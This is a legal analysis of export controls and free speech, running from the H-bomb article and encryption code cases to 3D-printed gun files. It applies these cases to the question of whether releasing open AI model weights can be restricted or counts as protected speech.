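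Under Edler, it mattered whether the foreign recipient intended a military use, but a footnote in the memo shows that the Justice Department's lawyers thought the real danger was the recipient's new technical capacity. A factory that learns to make missile parts can start making them at any time. By that reasoning, a published manual could be as dangerous as a consultant if readers learned as much from it. The constitutional line, however, depends on the relationship between speaker and recipient, not on what the recipient can do afterwards.

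### Heine's reports to Germany

Courts have been more lenient in espionage cases towards people who used open sources. Edmund Heine, a naturalised American who had worked for Ford abroad, collected information on the US aircraft industry for Germany around 1940. He read newspapers, magazines, catalogues and technical journals, wrote to manufacturers, and talked to factory employees and to attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed this into reports and sent them abroad. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to send a foreign country information "relating to the national defense" with intent or reason to believe it would help that country.

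In *United States v. Heine* (1945) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it was lawful to send abroad information that the armed services had made public, and he saw no reason to treat information they had never tried to withhold any differently. Heine's sources were open to anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" them. In effect, prosecutors had to show that the authorities had tried to keep the information secret, which they could not do. Heine's separate conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent stood.

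Hand's reading of the statute is more generous than the export rules. What a factory employee tells a visitor is not published in any of the ways that the ITAR or the EAR list, so an exporter could not safely treat it as public. Hand also gave no weight to Heine's work in putting the material together, although a short, organised report is what a foreign air force would want. Heine's work for Germany didn't help the government's case either, because the statute did not cover the information.

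### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 another court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about assembling public facts. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons kept the public ignorant without protecting anyone. He worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading encyclopaedias and magazines, touring weapons factories and interviewing people who knew the field. He then wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. A draft reached the Department of Energy before publication. The government asked the magazine to leave out the technical passages and sued when it refused.

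The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, not export law. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it or otherwise removed it from the category. The definition has no exclusion for published material and does not require that the data come from the government, so critics say the data is "born secret". *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, by two Justice Department officials (Cinquegrana and Shepherd, 1984), notes that the Act also covers basic research, which the export rules of the time mostly did not restrict. Disclosing restricted data is illegal if the person disclosing it has reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

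The magazine argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. The government agreed that some of the material was public but said the core was not. It added that earlier disclosures were not decisive even for the public parts, and that the court should compare their practical effect with that of the article, which would present certain concepts together for the first time.

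Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design and operating concepts in the manuscript. Theodore Postol, a physicist who gave evidence for the magazine, had used one of Bethe's published articles as a source.

On 28 March, Judge Robert Warren (1979) ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, finding that it had overcome the heavy presumption against stopping publication. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to a hydrogen bomb that he could not find "in the public realm".

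Warren also thought that the article would add something even where the facts were public, because Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Most people who saw the photograph could not have done the calculation.

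The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster by avoiding dead ends, though he did not think readers could build one from it without a large industrial base and skilled scientists. He described how French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked part of the way a nuclear chain reaction multiplies, and how no other physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, though the missing idea looked elementary once someone had pointed it out. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, which suggested that the information was harder to get than the magazine said.

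Warren decided the case by comparing the possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage freedom of the press, but the damage could be undone later. If he wrongly allowed it, the result could be nuclear war. This argument favours the government whenever the worst outcome is terrible enough, however unlikely it is. Warren did not estimate how much the article raised the chance of nuclear war, and his own view that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide suggests that the increase was small.

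Warren did not want the case to go further. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. He offered to appoint five mediators, but the magazine declined and appealed.

The government's claim that the information was secret then became untenable. A researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote a letter to a senator containing much of the information in Morland's article, and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the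 next day. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeals on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

According to Parker (2009), the opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979) still serves as a precedent for judges in classification cases. It is a weak precedent because it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge and no appeals court reviewed it. The judge's remarks about assembling public facts are weaker still, because he had already found that some of the concepts were not public and so did not need to decide whether a collection of purely public facts could be restricted. *Heine* is a final appeal judgment that supports the opposite conclusion, though it interprets a different statute.

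A company can own a trade secret in a combination of steps even if each step is known. In *United States v. Liew* (2017), the Ninth Circuit found no reversible error in the trial judge's jury instruction about compilations or in the judge's refusal to give the public disclosure instruction the defendants wanted. But that rule about combinations protects someone who assembled the steps and kept the result private, whereas Morland assembled his information himself and wanted to publish it.

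### A model trained on public text

Developers of open-weight models sometimes argue that a model trained on public text can only repeat what is already public. The court cases suggest several ways to test this claim.

Information that is public at home may not be public abroad. This difference mattered for Posey's paper manuals, which an American contractor could get more easily than a foreign army could. It matters less for a model's training text, most of which people can read from almost anywhere. It also makes *Posey* harder to use in support of a ban on posting weights. Norris defended export controls partly because they let the government leave information unrestricted at home. A developer can't effectively offer a file to every American while keeping it from everyone else, so a ban on posting the weights would also keep them from Americans, which is close to the result Norris wanted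 to avoid.

Scattered facts and assembled ones are harder to separate. Library readers have to combine facts from different books themselves, while a language model can draw on thousands of documents in one answer, which is roughly what Morland did for his readers. Under Warren's reasoning, this would add to what was already public. It would not under *Heine*, or under the instruction in Mak's trial if "information" means the individual facts. With so little case law, I doubt a court would treat assembly alone as decisive. Warren's view is still better for judging danger, because a good summary can save a weapons programme time.

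It also matters whether anyone has found the information. The reports at Los Alamos were available to any library visitor, but they were of no use to a foreign weapons designer who had never heard of them. A model can bring up an obscure report for someone who did not know to look for it. This probably helps a beginner much more than an expert, who already knows the literature. Courts have reason to prefer the simpler question of whether the document was publicly available, because an exporter can check that in advance but can't find out what strangers have read.

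The most difficult question is whether providing a model is more like publishing facts or giving expert help. A company that runs a model on its own computers and answers questions from a customer in North Korea is doing something for that customer, much as prosecutors said Griffith did. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download has no agreement with the users. In the Justice Department's terms, that developer looks like someone who publishes technical data without any link to a foreign company, and has the stronger constitutional position. But the downloaded model can then advise each user individually, as a consultant would. When the 1981 memo was written, only a person could answer questions about a published text.

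The burden of proof might not help a developer much either. If the government prosecuted someone for exporting unreleased weights as technical data, and the jury got the same instructions as in Mak's trial, the government would have to prove that the information in the file was not public. It could argue that the weights are themselves information that nobody outside the company had seen. The developer would reply that the relevant information is the knowledge a user can get out of the model, and that all of it came from public sources. No court has chosen between these views. If a court accepted the developer's view, the government would have to find nonpublic information in the model's answers, and a company that keeps its training data secret would have much of the evidence.

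The best reply to the claim that a model only repeats public information starts by accepting that every fact in its training text was public. Beginners often fail for reasons other than a lack of facts. Suppose someone follows a published chemical procedure and gets black tar instead of crystals. A textbook may contain the explanation, but it can't identify what went wrong in this person's flask. A capable model can ask about the temperature, suggest the most likely cause and change its advice after the next attempt. No document contains that exchange, so finding each sentence somewhere else would not show that the exchange was already public. Capable models can also work out answers that nobody has written down, as Taylor did from the photograph.

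This reply shows that a model can add something to public text, but not that a particular model does. A weak model may pick the wrong source or give confident advice that ruins the next attempt too. A model may also add nothing if an equally good one is already free to download, because then both the facts and the help in assembling them are public. Similarly, once a newspaper had printed Hansen's letter, an injunction against *The Progressive* had little left to protect. A developer can make this argument only if a competitor has already released a similar model.

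## The same code in a book and on a disk

The government could describe Howard Morland's article as something new because he had collected his facts from many places. It could not say the same of Philip Karn's floppy disk, because a published book already contained the encryption source code on it. Karn, a software engineer in San Diego, wanted to export the disk. The State Department let anyone export the book but classified the disk as a munition, and defended the difference in court by arguing that the disk was easier to use.

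### Karn's two requests

Part Five of Bruce Schneier's encryption textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, prints C source code for several ciphers, including DES, then the American standard. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether the book came under the ITAR. On 2 March the department answered that it did not, because the book was in the public domain, but said this answer did not cover the disks that readers could get from Schneier. A week later Karn asked about a disk holding the code from Part Five. The department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" on the Munitions List, as Judge Charles Richey recounted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

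Karn lost two appeals within the department. In October the U.S. Department of State (1994) told him that the public-domain exemption covered only technical data, which did not include encryption software. Publishing a technical drawing could therefore free it from the ITAR, but an encryption program remained controlled however many people had a copy. The following June the U.S. Department of State (1995) explained that technical data is mainly know-how, whereas the disk "can function to encrypt communications".

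The disk could not encrypt anything by itself. A user had to write short routines to get text in and out, then run a compiler, the program that turns source code into object code. The department thought this took little effort. It therefore distinguished information from a working product by how much work the user still had to do, and the book differed from the disk only in requiring more work.

### Five hours or two

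Karn sued in September 1995. In *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, his lawyers, Bass, Cooper and Trissell (1995), argued that there was no functional difference between the book and the disk. They estimated that an ordinary C programmer could make a working program from the disk in less than two hours and from the book in less than five, most of it typing and proofreading.

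The argument rests on three premises:

1. The book and the disk have the same content.
2. Turning the printed code into computer files costs almost nothing.
3. The control has no purpose except to keep that content from foreigners.

If all three are true, controlling the disk while the book is uncontrolled is pointless. The government conceded that people could scan or type the printed code and make it work, but it rejected Karn's account of the control's purpose. The National Security Agency wanted fewer foreigners to encrypt their messages, and a small inconvenience can matter for that purpose even if the method is public.

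The U.S. Department of State's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* asked whether a foreign user would be more likely to scan the pages, proofread them, fix any bugs and compile the result, or to insert Karn's disk, add the input and output routines and compile.

Karn had supplied their best evidence himself. To show how easy the job was, he had scanned the book's code for Triple DES, a stronger form of DES. The scanner confused the digit 0 with the letter O, and a vertical bar with the letter I. After he corrected the mistakes he could see, the compiler found more, and he noticed several misprints in the book. The program then failed its first test. He fixed another misprint, but it failed again, and he needed another hour to find the last error. The whole job took three and a half hours. On appeal, *Brief for the Appellees*, by Hunger, Holder and colleagues,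 pointed out that Karn had helped edit the book and contributed code to it, so few people abroad were likely to do as well.

This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to slow down ordinary users, who will not spend an evening looking for misprints in a cipher. It would do little to stop a foreign ministry, which can have one programmer do the work in an afternoon. Nobody has to do that work if the code is already online, and Karn said that foreign internet sites offered it. The government replied that some people had no internet access, and that others would trust a disk from Karn more than a file that a stranger might have altered. The point about access was fair in 1995 but would be weak today.

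The government also argued that if printed code was as usable as code on a disk, officials might have reason to control the book too. On appeal, its lawyers said that better scanners might lead the government to reconsider its treatment of printed code. Karn's three premises show at most that the book and the disk should be treated the same. To show that neither should be controlled, he also needed the constitutional protection given to books.

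Richey ruled for the government on 22 March 1996. He held that the bar on judicial review of Munitions List decisions covered the disk, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the control was aimed at the spread of encryption products, not at ideas. He found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently because Karn himself admitted that the book took more time and effort to use.

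That test requires only a reasonable connection between a rule and its purpose, and officials do not have to produce evidence of the connection. Richey therefore made no finding that keeping the disk in the United States measurably affected American intelligence. He also declined to consider whether the code was available abroad, which he treated as a foreign policy question for the president.

By the time the appeal was heard, President Clinton had moved export control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. The D.C. Circuit's *Philip R. Karn, Jr., Appellant, v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) sent the case back because of that change and left the constitutional questions open. Commerce then also refused to exempt the disk from export controls. Richey died in March 1997, and Judge Louis Oberdorfer took over the case. His February 1999 *Order* in the U.S. District Court for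 the District of Columbia called for a hearing solely on whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone who wanted to produce a working encryption program.

No court answered the question. In January 2000, new rules made public encryption source code effectively free to export, and Karn let his case be dismissed as moot. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, wrote that this was less satisfying than winning, but that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted.

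### Scanning the PGP books

While Karn's case was pending, volunteers in Europe used a far larger program to test his claim about the work needed to convert printed code into electronic form. The program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), encrypts email and files. In 1997 its maker published the source code of version 5.0 as a set of printed books. The Commerce rules did not cover printed encryption code, as the company pointed out in a notice that the OpenBSD Handbook reproduces.

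The company's books went to Europe legally, where people scanned them. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) reports that about 80 volunteers proofread the result. Each volunteer took 100 pages and needed a computer, but no scanner, to process each page's error-correcting code, according to the mailing list post *Re: New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997).

Version 5.5 went much faster. Ingmar Camphausen, who had helped to proofread 5.0, asked Ståle Schumacher and Teun Nijssen how they had done it, and made Nijssen's reply public in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998). Nijssen, who worked at Tilburg University's computer centre in the Netherlands, said the pair had spent roughly 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January scanning the books and correcting 5,000 pages of code. That is a little over a minute a page, or twice that if he meant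 100 hours each.

Most of the difference came from better books, which the publisher had printed in a clearer typeface with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces. The publisher also supplied a program for repairing scanning errors. Correcting a hundred pages took between half an hour and four hours. An automatic feeder turned most of the pages, but the pair threw away about 3,000 early scans because the quality was too low.

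A hundred hours is more than "almost nothing", and the 80 proofreaders of version 5.0 must have spent longer. But only the first people to convert the books had to do this work. If a thousand others then downloaded the files, the hundred hours came to six minutes per user. When the government compared the two options, it assumed that each foreign user would start from the paper. It is more useful to ask whether anyone with the skill will convert the material and share it.

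Someone was always likely to scan the PGP books, because the program was popular and its publisher wanted people to scan them. Obscure or dangerous material may not attract people willing to do this, and a criminal group that scans it may keep the result to itself. The government was also right that users care where a program comes from. Camphausen told readers that whether the pair had received special support mattered for the credibility of the international version, and Nijssen assured him that they had received none and would have refused it.

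### Files that make guns

In Karn's case, the government's lawyers compared two ways of teaching a foreigner how a gun works. An exporter could send a drawing, which is technical data, or the gun itself, which is still a weapon even if the recipient learns from it. A file for a 3D printer falls between the two because it is data that the printer can use to make the gun.

Defense Distributed, a company that wants people everywhere to have unrestricted access to firearms, puts such files online. From about 2013, the State Department treated posting them as an export under the ITAR. The company sued in Texas in 2015, arguing that requiring the department's approval before publication was unconstitutional. The trial judge refused to suspend the requirement. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld that decision, noting that harm from releasing the files could be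 permanent.

In April 2018 the department changed its position and agreed to a settlement that would let the company publish. Eight states then sued in Seattle, and in November 2019 the federal court there found the decision arbitrary and procedurally improper. Jones (2020) gives this history in *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

Meanwhile, the government was moving most non-automatic guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Under the EAR, anyone could then have freed a gun file from control by posting it on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to leave its definition of "published" unchanged, but many commenters objected. Its *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) added an exception to the definition, section 734.7(c).

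The exception applies to a file posted on the internet that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and will produce a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver. American law treats the frame or receiver as the gun. One example of such a file is G-code, which lists the machine's movements. These files stay under the EAR even when anyone can download them. BIS reasoned that they are "functional in nature" because they can cause a machine to make a gun. It did not extend the control to books and magazines, including those that explain how to make firearms, and said that the danger came from easy and untraceable distribution online.

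Seventeen states thought the rule was too weak and sued on the day BIS published it. Judge Jones blocked the transfer of control over gun files to Commerce in March 2020. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), and Courthouse News reported that the majority thought courts had no authority to review the change. Commerce's control of the files took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

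The exception depends on what a machine can do with a file, not on who can get it, which shows that a regulator can keep controlling an item after it becomes public. BIS could quickly add a similar exception for model weights, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency from the usual duty to consult the public first. Such an exception could still face a First Amendment challenge.

The difficulty is deciding how close to printable a file must be for the rule to cover it. Designers usually begin with a CAD file, which describes the shape of an object but which a printer cannot read. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* (2021), from the gun-control group Everytown, explains the states' argument that someone could avoid the rule by posting a CAD file with a link to free software that converts it. The states also gave Jones evidence that a user needed "virtually no expertise"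 to print a gun from a file that the printer could not at first read. Karn had also argued that conversion was easy, but he did so to free the disk from controls, while the states wanted the design file controlled.

Everytown wanted BIS to delete the words "ready for insertion", but they were still in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* in August 2026. Deleting them would close the gap but would bring the rule closer to covering ordinary drawings and instructions. BIS could instead cover any file that free software can convert within minutes. That would match the danger better, but a publisher might not know which programs exist. A file that was lawful to post one year could also need a licence the next. A test based on format is easier to apply but easier to avoid. Publishers who are unsure can ask BIS to classify a file, according to 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes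 EAR restrictions*.

### From a training paper to a laptop

Developers can release a language model's training method, the code that carries it out, the finished weights, or weights packaged for an ordinary computer. For Meta's LLaMA, most of these became public at different times. In February 2023 Meta published a paper describing how it had trained the models, but not the training code. The weights leaked in early March. About a week later a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest model, with about 7 billion weights, on a laptop.

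Meta reported that training this model took about 82,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $165,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The table gives rough estimates of what a user would have needed in 2023 to get a similar model running from each starting point.

| Starting point | Money | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | About $165,000 for one successful run, plus any failed ones | Months | A team that can write and debug training software |
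| Paper and training code | About the same, with fewer failed runs | Nearly two months on 64 processors, plus time to collect the text | Engineers who can run many processors together |
| Finished weights | A few dollars of rented computing | An afternoon | Some programming |
| Weights packaged for a laptop | Nothing, for someone who owns the laptop | Minutes, once downloaded | The ability to install a program |

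The training code mostly reduces the skill and time needed. The weights save nearly all the money, and packaging them saves an afternoon and a little programming. The weights save far more with the largest models, which can cost many millions of dollars to train. Packaging helps less with those models because they do not fit on a laptop, so users have to rent or buy bigger machines.

Karn's argument does not work for Meta's paper and weights, because their content is different. His disk held the same code as the book, but the paper did not contain the model's 7 billion weights, so nobody could copy them from it. A team that followed the paper would produce a model with different weights and, if all went well, similar abilities. Researchers at Berkeley did this with a project called OpenLLaMA and finished their 7-billion-weight model in June 2023, more than three months after the paper. So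 a developer cannot show that weights add nothing by pointing out that the method is public. That argument is stronger when the recipient is a government laboratory that already has the processors and engineers, since it may need only the paper and some time.

Karn's argument is much stronger when applied to raw and packaged weights. The numbers are the same apart from rounding, and once Gerganov released his program, other users did not have to work out the conversion themselves. A rule modelled on section 734.7(c) that covered only weights "ready to run" on a home computer would have the same gap as the gun rule, because people could post the raw weights beside a link to free conversion software.

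Exporting code as a printed book, which worked for PGP, would be impractical for model weights. Even if quantization reduced each of the 7 billion weights to a single printed character, the model would fill 1.4 million pages at 5,000 characters a page. At the PGP 5.5 scan's pace of 50 pages an hour, one person would need 28,000 hours to scan and correct them, or about 14 years of full-time work. A regulator could therefore leave printed weights uncontrolled and lose almost nothing. But it would be a mistake to cover only files posted on the internet, as section 734.7(c) does, because a developer could hand out the same weights on memory sticks at an open conference.

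Ease of use justifies control only if the thing that becomes easier is dangerous. BIS could specify what the gun files it controls do, because a file for a receiver is used to make a receiver. The same model weights can translate a letter, write a program or explain a chemical procedure, and packaging them for a laptop makes all of these easier. A "ready to run" test would therefore cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so a rule for weights would also need to test what the model can do.

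## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

A rule that lets developers release a model's weights only after the government has tested what the model can do would require them to get official permission to publish. Whether courts would accept such a rule depends partly on whether releasing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, which no court has decided. Lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about encryption programs, a program that unlocks DVDs, and files for printing guns.

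### How courts review limits on speech

Judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. It covers a book about bank robberies but not a bank robbery, even if people could learn something from watching one. The government can still restrict a covered activity with a good enough justification.

How strong a justification the government needs for restricting speech depends on whether the restriction targets the speech's content. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) imagine two laws about public service announcements. A law against showing cannabis in them targets their content, so it must pass strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom can. A law against televising any announcement after 10 p.m. applies regardless of content, so it faces only intermediate scrutiny.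 The government must show that the law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't restrict much more speech than that purpose requires.

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The 1979 order against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which a court found the danger great enough to block publication.

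A licensing requirement is also a prior restraint, but courts accept some licensing if the procedure is fair. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film without first submitting it to the state board of censors, as Maryland required. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the board could delay a film for too long and the exhibitor had to challenge its decision in court. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short fixed time and must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must review the decision promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike.

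These safeguards apply to licensing that depends on the content of speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without providing all the safeguards, because the permit decisions did not depend on anyone's message. The city still needed adequate standards for those decisions and a way to challenge them in court.

In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed themselves. The office thought a review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The State Department nevertheless continued to license encryption software without such guidelines or safeguards.

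### Three years to clear a paper

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether the ITAR controlled an encryption method he called Snuffle. Snuffle lets two people who share a secret key exchange private messages. He had described it in an academic paper and in two C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. In August the department answered that Snuffle was a defense article and needed a licence.

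Bernstein couldn't tell whether this answer included the paper. In July 1993 he asked again, listing the paper, the two programs, an explanation in English of how to use Snuffle, and instructions in English for programming a computer to use it. The department replied that all five were defense articles. After he had waited three years and sued in 1995, it said that its decisions had concerned only the programs and that the paper did not appear to be technical data. It also said that he could publish or teach the explanation and the instructions, but would need a licence if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software. Patel (1996) set out this correspondence in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

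Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, so he could bring his constitutional claim. She compared source code to mathematical and musical notation. She thought object code was speech too, but the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

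That December, Patel held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint because it had none of the *Freedman* safeguards. She also found the exemption for academic information too vague, but upheld the definition of "export" and the exemption for the public domain.

President Clinton had just moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. Clinton's order stated that encryption software was controlled for its "functional capacity", not for any information in it. The new rules denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published material and fundamental research, but a note exempted printed books of source code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), Judge Patel of the Northern District of California called that note "somewhat baffling". She held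 that these rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint, but limited her order to Bernstein and people who wanted to use or discuss his program.

### The appeal ruling that the court withdrew

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision two to one. According to Judge Cheryl Krause's later summary in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a case about gun files, the majority held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because the evidence showed that they preferred it for stating ideas precisely, testing them and reviewing one another's work. The majority did not say that all code is speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

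The government argued that it could require a license for the code because of what the code did. The majority replied that people also write source code for other people to read, and that the code's function did not remove its First Amendment protection.

The panel then examined the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. This left them almost unlimited discretion. Like Patel, the panel noted the lack of court review. It also found that the president had no deadline for deciding applications that officials referred to the White House, and that the department only had to answer appeals within a reasonable time. The majority struck the scheme down for these defects, which Commerce could have repaired, and did not hold that the government could never license the export of encryption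 code.

That September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, because Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but Krause says that the court called off the rehearing as moot. Krause's account fits better because Commerce was running the controls by then. Bernstein then challenged the remaining rules, but Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

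The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, and neither are a trial judge's rulings. The lack of binding precedent matters because many American AI developers are based in California, where Ninth Circuit precedents apply. Other courts still cite the opinion for its reasoning, and Krause called it "illuminating" despite its status.

### Junger and the DVD program

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court observed that programmers use source code to communicate, just as musicians use scores that most people can't read.

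*Junger* is broader than *Bernstein* because the court did not look for evidence of how people used the code. It considered what the code could do only when judging whether the government's restriction was justified. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules would survive that test. Unlike *Bernstein*, *Junger* is still binding in its circuit.

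*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a developer may gain little from having code count as speech. Film studios sued the publisher Eric Corley for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that DeCSS could be speech, in both source code and object code, because programmers could learn from it. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the studios, reasoning that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not the information it conveyed.

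The court reasoned that programmers are not speaking in the constitutional sense when they send commands to a computer, but that their communication with a program's users may be protected, depending on whether the program engages the user's mind. A year earlier, the same court had denied protection to software that gave currency traders buy and sell signals, because its makers meant customers to follow them automatically. Under this approach, a model that explains a tax rule to a reader has a better claim to protection than DeCSS, which needed only a click or two from its user.

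### The New Jersey gun files

The newest appeals ruling requires more of anyone who claims that code is speech. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, the company that had fought the State Department over its gun files, challenged the law. A federal judge dismissed the complaint because it did not explain what was expressive about the files. The judge invited the company to add details, but the company appealed instead.

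The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone who claims First Amendment protection must show that the restriction affects a use of the code that communicates ideas. The court will consider the code's technical form, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything.

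Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. In her view, playing or composing music is always expressive, but code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If every program were speech, people who distribute ransomware could invoke the First Amendment.

The company also argued that its files were information, and that the Supreme Court had said in 2011 that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause replied that this remark had not been necessary to the 2011 decision. She thought the files were more like aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass.

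The complaint was unusually weak. It listed many file formats without identifying which could run a printer, and some of the files were plain text about firearms law, which New Jersey did not prohibit sharing. So the court did not decide whether a gun file is speech when the complaint describes it adequately, how strictly to review the law, or whether the law is a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is right for a company in a circuit that had never addressed the question, but the Third Circuit's rule requires companies to prove more than *Junger* did.

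In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that the circuits disagree about when a court should consider what code does. They say the Sixth Circuit considers it after accepting that the code is speech, while the Third Circuit considers it before. They also stress that the files cannot run by themselves and are "mere information stores". According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response. By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

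### Numbers that nobody reads

In early 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. The group cited the source-code cases. Rozenshtein replied that those cases actually count against it. His argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects code only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one.
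2. People do not generally use weights to express ideas to one another. They use them to make a computer run a model.
3. So there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

To support the first premise, he borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to teach someone how a new padlock works may be to hand it over and let them take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover everything.

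To support the second premise, Rozenshtein shows the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows some Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers in the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, made a longer version of the argument in mid-2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models either to certify that a model lacked certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against misuse, which would have been hard to do for open weights. The governor vetoed it that September. The article argues that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because an automated training process produces them and no human writes them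 or can read them. Leading researchers had needed months and a great deal of computing to begin to work out what was going on inside one medium-sized model.

The second premise is mostly right about how people use weights, but researchers also study them. They compare versions of a model, look for the parts that produce a behaviour, and publish weights so that others can check their results. A defender of Rozenshtein's view can answer that studying an object is different from receiving a message through it, as the padlock shows. This answer works well for someone who only examines a model, but less well for a laboratory that releases weights with a paper as evidence for its claims, because the laboratory is then using the weights as part of a scientific argument.

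The first premise is more doubtful as a statement of the law. The *Bernstein* panel did not ask whether expression outweighed function, and the Third Circuit excludes only purely functional code from First Amendment coverage. A file can be mainly a tool and still have some expressive use, and under Krause's test a court might find that the First Amendment covers that use.

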